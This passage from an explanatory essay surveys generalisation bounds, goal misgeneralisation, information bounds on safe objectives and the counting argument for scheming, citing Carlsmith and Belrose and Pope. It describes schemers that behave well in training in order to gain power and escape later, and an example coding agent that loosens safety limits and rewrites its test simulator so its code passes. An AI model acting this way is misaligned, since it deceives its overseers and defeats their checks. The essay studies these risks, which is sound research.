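The guarantee covers only new draws of the next token after contexts that appear in the data, not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues show that the quantity it bounds still closely tracks performance on other tasks across several sizes of GPT-2.

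*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the square-root term with one that shrinks faster as data grows. In its worked example, a model with about 20 training tokens per weight, compressed to three bits per weight, has a training loss of about 2, and its loss on new tokens is at most 1.8 higher. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 7, and a loss of 3.8 to 1 in 45. Random guessing over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.

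*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) now gives the tightest bounds for pretraining, by compressing the training process instead of the finished weights. A "student" model repeatedly generates candidate texts from a shared random seed, and a "teacher" model selects which of them the student trains on. Anyone with the seed can recreate the student from a record of these selections, which is short when the two models make nearly the same predictions. The record takes about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. For models with billions of weights, the resulting bound is tighter than one based on storing each weight in 4 bits, even assuming that such storage loses no accuracy.

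This method also reverses the trend that Lotfi and colleagues found. At a fixed level of performance, larger models have shorter codes, and the bound improves with size. However, the guarantee applies to the student, not to an ordinary model trained directly on the data, and computing it requires a special training process.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the accuracy of policies trained by reward on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. They count only the bits needed to describe how training changed an existing model. With 10,000 training prompts and many sampled answers to each, a 100-bit change would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and a 1,000-bit change would lower it by about 19. An ordinary adapter with a million 16-bit weights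 would make the bound vacuous. Their compressed policies keep 84–97% of the performance of normally fine-tuned policies. The guaranteed accuracy is 9–51% above the original model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

A fresh test is usually better for certifying one finished policy. If the policy was fixed before anyone chose the test, the size of the class no longer matters, and 10,000 new prompts are enough to guarantee its accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points with 99% confidence. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why a policy that fits its training data also works on new data of the same kind.

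### What a small average error leaves open

None of these guarantees rules out a bad goal, because they limit only average error on a given distribution. Suppose one situation in a thousand includes a request to stop, and a policy ignores every such request but is otherwise perfect. Its error is 0.1%, well below an ε of 5%, and there is a 69% chance that 370 examples include no such request. Lowering ε to 0.1% means the 20-bit class needs about 18,500 examples. If the requests occur only after training, no number of training examples can rule out this policy.

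*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an early demonstration with trained agents, in the CoinRun experiments from which Krakovna and Kramar took their example. After training with the coin always at the right-hand end, the agent usually ran there even when the coin was elsewhere, while still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended.

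Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. In the 2% case, an agent that always ran to the end would have missed the coin in at most 2% of training levels, so it would have met a guarantee with an ε of 5% both before and after the change. The learned behaviour changed even though the bound stayed the same. Vast numbers of policies also fit the varied levels without seeking the coin elsewhere, but training did not usually produce one of them.

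How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. By contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and found that the agent then collected coins anywhere.

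Other experiments show how an agent may generalise when its training is ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, although its training was consistent with either choice. They also found that in CoinRun the part of the agent that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different proxies, which makes it harder to identify a single goal for such an agent.

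*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states the CoinRun pattern as a theorem. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy goal can reduce true reward in a share α of training levels, then a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average in training. Such a policy can pass training that guarantees only a return within ε of the best, provided α is no more than ε. It may lose far more after deployment. If 90% of the new levels separate the two goals, and pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by more than 0.8 in each, the policy can lose more than 0.72 on average. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but gives no probability, since it does not model which policies training favours.

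They propose training on the worst case instead of the average. An adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is largest, and the agent trains on those. Because the agent observes which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in all of them. Any policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so under every mixture of levels it might later face. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, although they sometimes failed to find such a policy.

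This stronger guarantee requires that the developer can create levels that separate the two goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. *CoinRun* (2023) relaxes the second condition. Its agent continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved, and it learned to collect the coin without receiving any reward information there. But the agent did see the new levels. If both goals have the same best actions in every level available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary cannot find a level that separates them.

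## How many bits a safe objective needs

Learning theory can guarantee low average error, but that is less reassuring when a capable agent searches for the cases in which its objective is wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer must supply, at a minimum, before such an agent is safe.

A goal here is a reward function over outcomes. The true reward function r* scores every outcome from −1 to 1 according to the designer's preferences. The agent never receives r*. Instead, it learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under a proxy r̂. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives "consequentialist" because both functions depend only on outcomes. The model doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating what people do.

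In their main example, a coding agent runs the software of an electricity grid, and an outcome is everything the agent will observe from then on. Suppose the proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that sensors trigger, so the agent loosens the sensors' safety limits. It also rewrites the simulator so its code still passes. The designer could patch the proxy against either trick after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

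### Information about the true reward

They measure what the proxy contains by its mutual information with r*, written I(r*; r̂), which is the average number of bits by which knowing r̂ reduces uncertainty about r*. Suppose r* is equally likely to be any of eight reward functions. A proxy that identifies r* exactly carries 3 bits, and one that reveals only which half of the list contains it carries 1 bit. An untrained neural network carries 0 bits about r*, regardless of its file size.

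Mutual information sets a minimum length for the designer's message. Suppose the designer sends k bits, and the agent has no other source of information about r* when it builds the proxy r̂. The message can't carry more than k bits of information about r*, and processing it can't add any, so k ≥ I(r*; r̂). The message may be program code, a written list of principles or a set of human choices between pairs of outcomes. If its length can vary with r*, the average length may be slightly below I(r*; r̂), but when I(r*; r̂) is 2.3 million bits, the difference is at most 23 bits.

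### Random behaviour and random goals

To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about r*. One follows a policy chosen without any information about the environment either. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The highest expected true reward such a policy can achieve is the "contemporary value", V0.

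The other agent knows its environment perfectly but maximises an unrelated reward function, such as an untrained network that turns camera images into numbers. A superintelligent robot with this goal might rearrange the world to produce strange images. The "primordial value", V̄, is the best expected true reward from optimising an unrelated reward function, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ and σ̄ to be close to zero and V0 to be much higher. An agent that maximised −r* would do far worse than V̄.

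They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V0. At the highest threshold, an agent that is only slightly worse than useless counts as catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world worse than if nobody had deployed it, but nobody would call that catastrophic. Their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), addresses this problem by introducing degrees of catastrophe. Its scale runs from the value without any agent down to the "orthogonal value", the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random state at every step. If these values are 0.6 and 0, an agent that achieves 0.59 undoes less than 2% of the benefits people had before, and one that achieves 0.06 undoes 90%.

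### The bound and a proof for a simple case

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about. It depends on the environment, so we average it over the environments the agent might face. Let p_att be the largest such average for any outcome. Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

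I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p_att) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here d(a ‖ b) = a log2(a/b) + (1 − a) log2((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b. It is the average evidence, in bits, that a toss of the first coin provides against its being the second. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution and are independent of what the agent can attain.

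Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case first. Each outcome is safe, with a true reward of 1, with probability p_safe, and otherwise has a reward of 0. Each outcome also carries one of L labels, assigned at random. The environment selects one label at random, and only outcomes with that label are attainable, so p_att = 1/L. The proof has five steps:

1. The designer fixes the proxy without knowing which label the environment will select. For every label, the proxy therefore already determines a favourite, the outcome with the highest proxy reward among those with that label.
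2. All labels are equally likely, so the agent's expected true reward is the average, over the labels, of the probability that the favourite is safe.
3. A favourite chosen without information is safe with probability p_safe. Raising this probability to v takes at least d(v ‖ p_safe) bits about the outcomes with that label.
4. Outcomes with different labels have independent rewards, so information about one group is no help with another, and the bits for all L labels add up.
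5. The divergence is convex, which means that for a given average the total is smallest when every favourite is equally likely to be safe. An average of at least V† therefore requires at least L × d(V† ‖ p_safe) bits.

For example, if there are four labels and one in 16 outcomes is safe, a proxy that always leads to a safe outcome must contain at least 4 × 4 = 16 bits. A proxy that leads to a safe outcome half the time must contain at least 4.2 bits.

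The general proof uses the proxy's ranking of outcomes instead of labels. No outcome can account for more than a share p_att of the agent's results on average, so the results depend on at least 1/p_att outcomes near the top of the ranking. The proxy must contain information about all of them. The term σ̄/2 appears because the proof must allow for negative rewards.

The divergence roughly measures the information needed to single out one safe outcome. If b is small, d(V† ‖ b) is close to V† × log2(1/b), and log2(1/b) is about 20 bits when b is one in a million. The factor 1/p_att arises because a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't bring it about. If each outcome is attainable in one environment in a thousand, the designer needs a contingency plan listing about a thousand safe outcomes.

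### From kilobytes to millions of terabytes

If V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p_att = 10^−6, the divergence is 2.33 bits and the bound is 2.33 million bits, or 0.29 megabytes, about as much as the text of a short novel. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most 1 bit, so a designer relying on such choices would need at least 2.33 million of them. At one per minute, that is a year's work for about 19 people, which is expensive but which a large company could easily afford.

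The table shows how the bound changes if V† stays at 0.5.

| p_att | V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.1 | 0.01 | 10^−6 | 10^−100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 92 bytes | 291 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes | 21 kilobytes |
| 10^−6 | 92 kilobytes | 291 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes | 21 megabytes |
| 10^−12 | 92 gigabytes | 291 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes | 21 terabytes |
| 10^−18 | 92,000 terabytes | 291,000 terabytes | 1.1 million terabytes | 21 million terabytes |

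Attainability, p_att, affects the bound most, because the bound is inversely proportional to it but grows only logarithmically with 1/(V̄ + σ̄/2). The threshold V† has a moderate effect. When V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, raising V† from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the divergence from 0.2 to 5.5 bits.

If we keep the original values and vary only p_att, the bound reaches one terabyte when p_att is about 3 × 10^−13 and a million terabytes when it is about 3 × 10^−19. A proxy reward model with 7 billion 16-bit weights can store at most about 1.1 × 10^11 bits, which is less than a terabyte, so under the theorem's assumptions it can't be safe if p_att is below 2 × 10^−11.

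Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for their coding agent. Specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, they suggest, and the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. But the divergence measures the bits needed to single out a safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. If half of all outcomes were safe, about one bit would be enough, however long their descriptions. With p_att = 10^−6, a bound of a million terabytes would require V̄ + σ̄/2 to be about one in 10^(4.8 trillion).

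A number that small is conceivable if outcomes are terabytes of raw data, since nearly all strings of that length are noise. The designer would then use most of the message to tell the agent, one outcome at a time, that people don't want noise.

Raw data also makes p_att tiny for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the grid's sensors record 1,000 random bits that no policy can influence and nobody cares about. Then no exact sequence of observations can have an attainability above 2^(−1,000), or about 10^−301, and the bound becomes extremely large.

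### When the agent can generalise

Theorem 2 addresses this by dividing the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and different cells have independent rewards, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound has the same form, but p_att is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. Outcomes that differ only in the 1,000 random bits belong to the same cell, so those bits no longer affect the bound.

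How much this lowers the bound depends on how attainability varies within a cell. Marklund and colleagues consider a deterministic environment in which the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then exactly as attainable as a single outcome, so a bound in the millions of bits stays there. They find it natural for similar outcomes to be about equally attainable, and conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem.

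At the opposite extreme, suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each of which is attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is attainable is 63%. With the other values from the first example, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Real cases probably lie in between. An obstacle that blocks one way of keeping a city's lights on often leaves others open, but the loss of a power station may block many at once.

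The bound also depends only on the easiest cell, even if that cell is useless. If an agent can always switch itself off, and the model treats everything that follows as one cell, then p_att is 1 and the bound is 2.3 bits. A bound this low is plausible because a designer can make an agent harmless with a short objective that rewards being off. When the bound is low, the theorem gives no reason to think that a safe and useful objective needs more than a few bits, but it doesn't prove that a few bits are enough.

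### Are human preferences a random table?

If rewards are independent, r* is a table of random entries, so knowing that people dislike one kind of blackout tells us nothing about whether they dislike another. The no-free-lunch theorem and Krakovna and Kramar's uniform choice among compatible goals also treat known cases as uninformative about unseen ones. As with Shannon's circuits, a result that holds for almost all functions may not hold for the ones people want.

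Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give chess as an example of a reward function that is easy to write down in full: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. The rule fits on one line no matter how many positions it covers. Van Roy doubts that anything similar is possible in more complex domains, where listing rewards exhaustively is impractical.

The length of a full description of a person's preferences also caps the number of bits a proxy can need. If someone could write r* as a one-gigabyte program, no proxy would need more than 8 × 10^9 bits. With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, Theorem 1 would require more than that once p_att fell below about 3 × 10^−10, so its assumptions could not hold there. In their follow-up, Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could, with enough time, specify their own preferences, and they interpret the distribution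 of r* as designers' uncertainty about that specification. The number of bits a safe proxy could need then depends on the specification's length, which nobody knows.

The assumption that rewards are independent of what is attainable is also doubtful, for reasons the follow-up itself gives. People have long been changing the world to suit themselves, and they evolved to want things that were already there, such as oxygen. The present state of the world therefore contains information about human preferences that a designer doesn't have to send.

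The gap between random behaviour and random goals is also an assumption. In the simple case, the share of safe policies is assumed to be larger than the share of safe outcomes, so 60% of policies could be safe when only 1% of outcomes are. The construction pairs the first safe policy with the first safe attainable outcome, the second with the second, and so on without running out, because both sets are countably infinite. The example of the robot that falls over makes the gap plausible for an agent that needs skill to do anything, but an untrained controller already running a chemical plant might do serious damage.

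The gap also depends on what the agent can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe, because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. If an agent has few ways to cause harm, even optimising an unrelated reward function does little damage, and V̄ is close to V0. With V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.4, V† at 0.5 and p_att still at 10^−6, the bound is about 29,000 bits, or under 4 kilobytes.

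### Weaker optimisation

The bound applies to an agent that maximises its proxy exactly. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and shifts only partly towards those with a high proxy reward, weighting each policy by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward), where λ is the optimisation pressure. For any number of bits above zero, some proxy with at most that much information and some positive λ together give an expected true reward above V0. The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some of the starting policies must sometimes turn out better than others.

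Suppose there are two starting policies, one leading to an outcome worth 0.4 and the other to an outcome worth 0.6. Nobody knows which is which, so choosing at random gives an expected true reward of 0.5. The proxy is one-tenth of the true reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and it carries less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the true reward. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward grows because the proxy scores the better policy higher slightly more often than not. At λ = 0, it grows at a rate equal to the proxy's scale times the variance of the true values, which is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per unit of λ.

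A gain this small is of little use, and the theorem gives no general way to find the pressure at which gains turn into losses. Marklund and colleagues compare limiting this pressure to the existing practices of keeping a language model close to its pretrained version and stopping training early. They acknowledge that both practices also limit how much value the system can produce.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, also recommend limited optimisation, based on a model that counts errors instead of bits. In its finite version, people give each state of the world a value from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the agent's values differ from theirs in at most a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a single wrong value can be catastrophic, because the agent may assign a 1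 to the worst state. In their railway example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, giving four possible states. People value a crash at 0 and the other three states at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that agrees about those three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash.

If people regard some states as perfect and assign at least three different values across all states, catastrophe is guaranteed only if the agent misjudges more states than there are perfect ones. With 99 perfect states out of 1,000, the agent must undervalue all 99 and overvalue the worst state, so it must be wrong about at least 100 states, or 10% of the total.

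These results show that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. The bound in bits is stronger in that it applies to every proxy that carries too little information, but it limits only the average result and assumes independent rewards.

Cross and colleagues mention quantilisers, agents that pick at random from the share of actions they rate highest. If an agent has 1,000 actions and badly overvalues one of them, a maximiser takes that action every time, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 10% takes it one time in 100.

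### Learning preferences along the way

Marklund and colleagues' other remedy is to keep updating the objective. In their theorems, the designer sends all the information before the agent learns about the environment, so the proxy must cover every contingency. An agent that asks later needs guidance only on outcomes it can attain. Suppose that in the labelled case there are a million labels and one outcome in 100 is safe. A fixed proxy that always leads to a safe outcome must carry at least 6.6 million bits. An agent that already knows the attainable label could instead describe outcomes with that label one at a time and bring about the first one the designer approves, which would take 100 answers on average.

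This saving assumes that the agent describes outcomes honestly and that the designer can recognise a safe one, which may be hard if a full description takes terabytes. Van Roy makes the same case with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie aware of its uncertainty could have asked whether that included food.

An earlier model, which doesn't count bits, supports the case for interaction. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that leave out some of the features people care about. One example is a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system maximises only revenue and engagement.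 The total can first rise to 20, with all four at 5, but it ends at 14.1, with revenue and engagement each at about 7.1 and the other two at zero.

In the general model, the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted feature can fall far enough and every extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss by regularly updating the objective to cover the features that currently matter most. This works if the system sacrifices omitted features only to improve the ones in its objective, and does not change the world faster than people can respond. Cross and colleagues report a criticism by Neth (2026) that the model considers only proxies that ignore some features completely, although a proxy could also include every feature in a simplified form.

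More feedback doesn't help if the agent misinterprets it. People often choose an option because of what it will lead to later, but a standard method of learning from choices can treat the option as rewarding in itself. Van Roy describes an agent that learned *Montezuma's Revenge* from human choices and got stuck at the top of a ladder, a spot that is valuable only because it leads to a key.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an earlier paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, shows how small such an error can be. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 20, and each attempt takes about 100 steps and passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. Repeated attempts average about 0.19 per step. If the proxy instead gives the intermediate state a reward of 1, an agent gets more proxy reward by staying there, where its true reward is −1 per step.

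The feedback channel can also be a limit. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) derives a minimum level of risk from the complexity of people's values and the capacity of the channel that conveys them. More samples alone can't reduce the risk below that level.

Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. But developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed weights, which doesn't explicitly optimise anything. Some researchers worry that such a model may still behave as if it were maximising an objective, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such a model is safe to future work.

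## The counting argument for scheming

The best-known counting argument about trained AI systems concerns schemers, which behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out this argument and assesses it at length. A goal here is a motive inside the system, and a system that acquired one in training can still pursue it after its weights stop changing.

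Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power. The estimate assumes that the model is somewhat more capable than a human, pursues goals, understands how its developers train it, and has learned by standard methods on long, real-world tasks.

### The strict and hazy versions

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training rewards its actions. Carlsmith lists four kinds of model that would do well:

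- A "training saint" wants gold coins in the current episode.
- A misgeneralised model wants something else that closely tracks getting the coins.
- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something in the long run, and collects coins now because doing badly might lead its developers to change its goals.

To do well in training, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over all time. So more schemers than non-schemers do well in training. Other things equal, we should therefore expect stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in many small steps, to produce a schemer. Carlsmith notes that the space of goals seems infinite, so "more" refers to a measure rather than a count.

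Counting arguments often ignore selection. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. The argument for scheming partly avoids this objection because it counts only goals that have survived selection for high reward.

The strict version of the argument concludes that schemers are more likely simply because there are more possible schemers. This works if SGD is equally likely to produce each individual model, but Carlsmith doubts that it is, because whole kinds of model may differ in ways that affect what SGD selects. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Suppose the city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If Bob is equally likely to choose any restaurant, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. If he chooses a cuisine first and we know nothing about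 his tastes, the chance is 33%. Similarly, if the four kinds of model are equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 25%, however many goals schemers can have. Carlsmith's own estimate is also 25%, but this is a coincidence, since he presents it as a rough overall judgement.

Training may easily overcome even a huge ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of SGD can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. However, those steps help only if training treats schemers differently from non-schemers. If both get the same reward, something other than reward has to produce that difference. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning that scheming requires. A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves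 its goal and keep checking for chances to escape, while a non-schemer can spend that effort on the task.

The hazy version is the one that persuades Carlsmith. It holds that a model could become a schemer in many ways and still do well in training, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a good reason why training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters. Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, since that requires one particular goal. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and wonders whether it moves him partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

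### The parallel with overfitting

A network overfits if it matches its training data but does badly on new data. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that the same kind of argument implies that networks should always overfit. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new data. More networks overfit than generalise, so by this argument we should expect SGD to produce one that overfits.

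They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gives the right sum for more than half of the remaining pairs, yet the trained network did generalise to new sums. The count also suggests that wider networks, which can compute more functions, should generalise worse, but they usually generalise better.

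Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. The researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data, and found weights that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Some of these weights were close to those that ordinary SGD found, which scored 98.5%.

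The parallel shows that an outcome isn't likely just because more functions produce it. Belrose and Pope think it also defeats the hazy version, because many researchers once had the same vague expectation about overfitting and were wrong. Carlsmith answers that the expectation was reasonable before anyone had the evidence. If we learn that Bob played golf last week, although his city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we can infer that he likes golf, but not what he eats. Similarly, SGD's bias towards networks that generalise is evidence against schemers only if schemers lack the property that SGD favours. It isn't obvious that they lack it, because a schemer may pursue the same goal on old and new data.

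### Three answers to one question about chords

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that every outcome should get the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes, as Bertrand's paradox shows.

An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle. How likely is a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, to be longer than a side of the triangle?

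- **Random ends.** Pick two points on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls between the other two corners, which happens with probability 1/3.
- **Random distance from the centre.** Pick a point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
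- **Random midpoint.** Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something different. For example, points spread evenly over the area inside the circle are not spread evenly by distance from the centre, since three quarters of them are more than half a radius away from it. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

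The probability of scheming likewise depends on which outcomes are treated as equally likely. It is 50% if they are "schemer" and "non-schemer", 25% if they are Carlsmith's four kinds of model, and almost exactly 100% if they are individual goals and those that lead to scheming outnumber the rest by 2^100 to 1.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid in general. Carlsmith asks what they would replace it with. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to give each person a roughly one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer. But people are already separate units we can count, and we have no similar way to tell whether "wants paperclips" and "wants red paperclips" are one goal or two.

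The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle of indifference to variables that explain others. This could save the argument for scheming from the parallel with overfitting if an AI system had a "goal slot", a separate part containing a goal that the rest of the system pursues. Goals would then explain behaviour, so we could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between functions.

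Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces goal slots, because networks usually do better when they learn a task as a whole than when they combine separate, reusable parts. They regard goals mainly as descriptions of patterns in behaviour. They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not be its goal in any useful sense. Suppose a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would probably pick one that exploits a flaw in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

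Carlsmith replies that people do act on explicit goals. Someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI system that plans in this way could scheme. But even if a system has a slot for a goal, some goals may be more likely to fill it than others, so the strict version of the counting argument would still need an argument for the probability it assigns to each goal.

### Counting programs instead of functions

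Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had made a counting argument for scheming before Carlsmith, replied that the parallel with overfitting relies on counting functions, when we should count programs or parameterisations (settings of the weights). A simple function usually has more of these than a complicated one, because it leaves more bits free to vary.

For example, suppose every program is 100 bits long, and a program for a straight line needs 20 bits and ignores the rest. The other 80 bits can take any values, so 2^80 programs compute the same line. Suppose also that memorising the data takes 80 bits, of which 20 determine the answers on new points. There are then 2^20 memorising functions with 2^20 programs each, or 2^40 programs in total. Memorising functions outnumber the line by about a million to one, but programs that compute the line outnumber programs that memorise by about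 a trillion to one.

This removes the absurd prediction about overfitting, but it doesn't settle whether schemers outnumber non-schemers. Suppose a non-schemer needs 40 bits to specify the right goal. In a schemer those bits can take any values, but it needs extra machinery to plan its deception. If that machinery takes 30 bits, schemers outnumber non-schemers by 2^10, or about 1,000, to one. If it takes 50 bits, non-schemers outnumber schemers by the same ratio.

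In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter argued that the machinery for scheming shouldn't count against schemers if we already assume a powerful system, since such a system can plan and deceive anyway. Carlsmith, by contrast, guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values, so a schemer's simpler goal saves only the bits needed to make one of those concepts the goal.

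Turner doubted that Hubinger's argument had always been about parameterisations. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger had said that there was essentially one model that shares human goals directly, but a huge number that behave well only to avoid the consequences of misbehaving. Turner objected that many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Reordering the 100 units in one layer of a network, for instance, gives about 9 × 10^157 such settings. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for an audience. At the talk, he had told a questioner that he meant either weights or functions, and that the two matched almost one-to-one.

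Turner says a repaired counting argument would need to compare the volumes of weight settings that lead to scheming and to other behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions. According to Turner, Hubinger agrees that researchers don't yet understand the space of weights well enough to do this. Experiments have measured such volumes for simple functions, but not for motives.

### Arguments that rely less on counting

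Carlsmith also objected that Belrose and Pope had left out two arguments about the path training takes. In one, a model happens to acquire a long-term goal early on, then comes to understand its training and behaves well to protect that goal. In the other, the model already understands its training, and turning it into a schemer is the easiest way for SGD to improve its performance.

These arguments don't need SGD to pick goals at random, but they still depend partly on how many goals lead to scheming. The more such goals there are, the more likely training is to come across one or to have one nearby. Belrose and Pope quote Carlsmith's remark that some version of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments he finds compelling.

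Another commenter thought that the parallel with overfitting depends on engineers having already solved that problem. Early attempts to train networks presumably often overfitted, and people then found ways to prevent it. Nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This is a fair warning, especially as a schemer would try to hide its scheming from engineers. But the strict version of the argument still fails, because even badly trained networks are nothing like random draws from the functions that fit their examples. If every such function were equally likely, a network would have practically no chance of getting even 60% of new sums right, a score that an engineer would complain about.

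Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify such a low number, but they also briefly give some positive reasons. Networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith found this kind of evidence more interesting than the dispute about indifference, because good evidence about what SGD favours would quickly outweigh any prior based on counting.

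### Turner's complaint about policy

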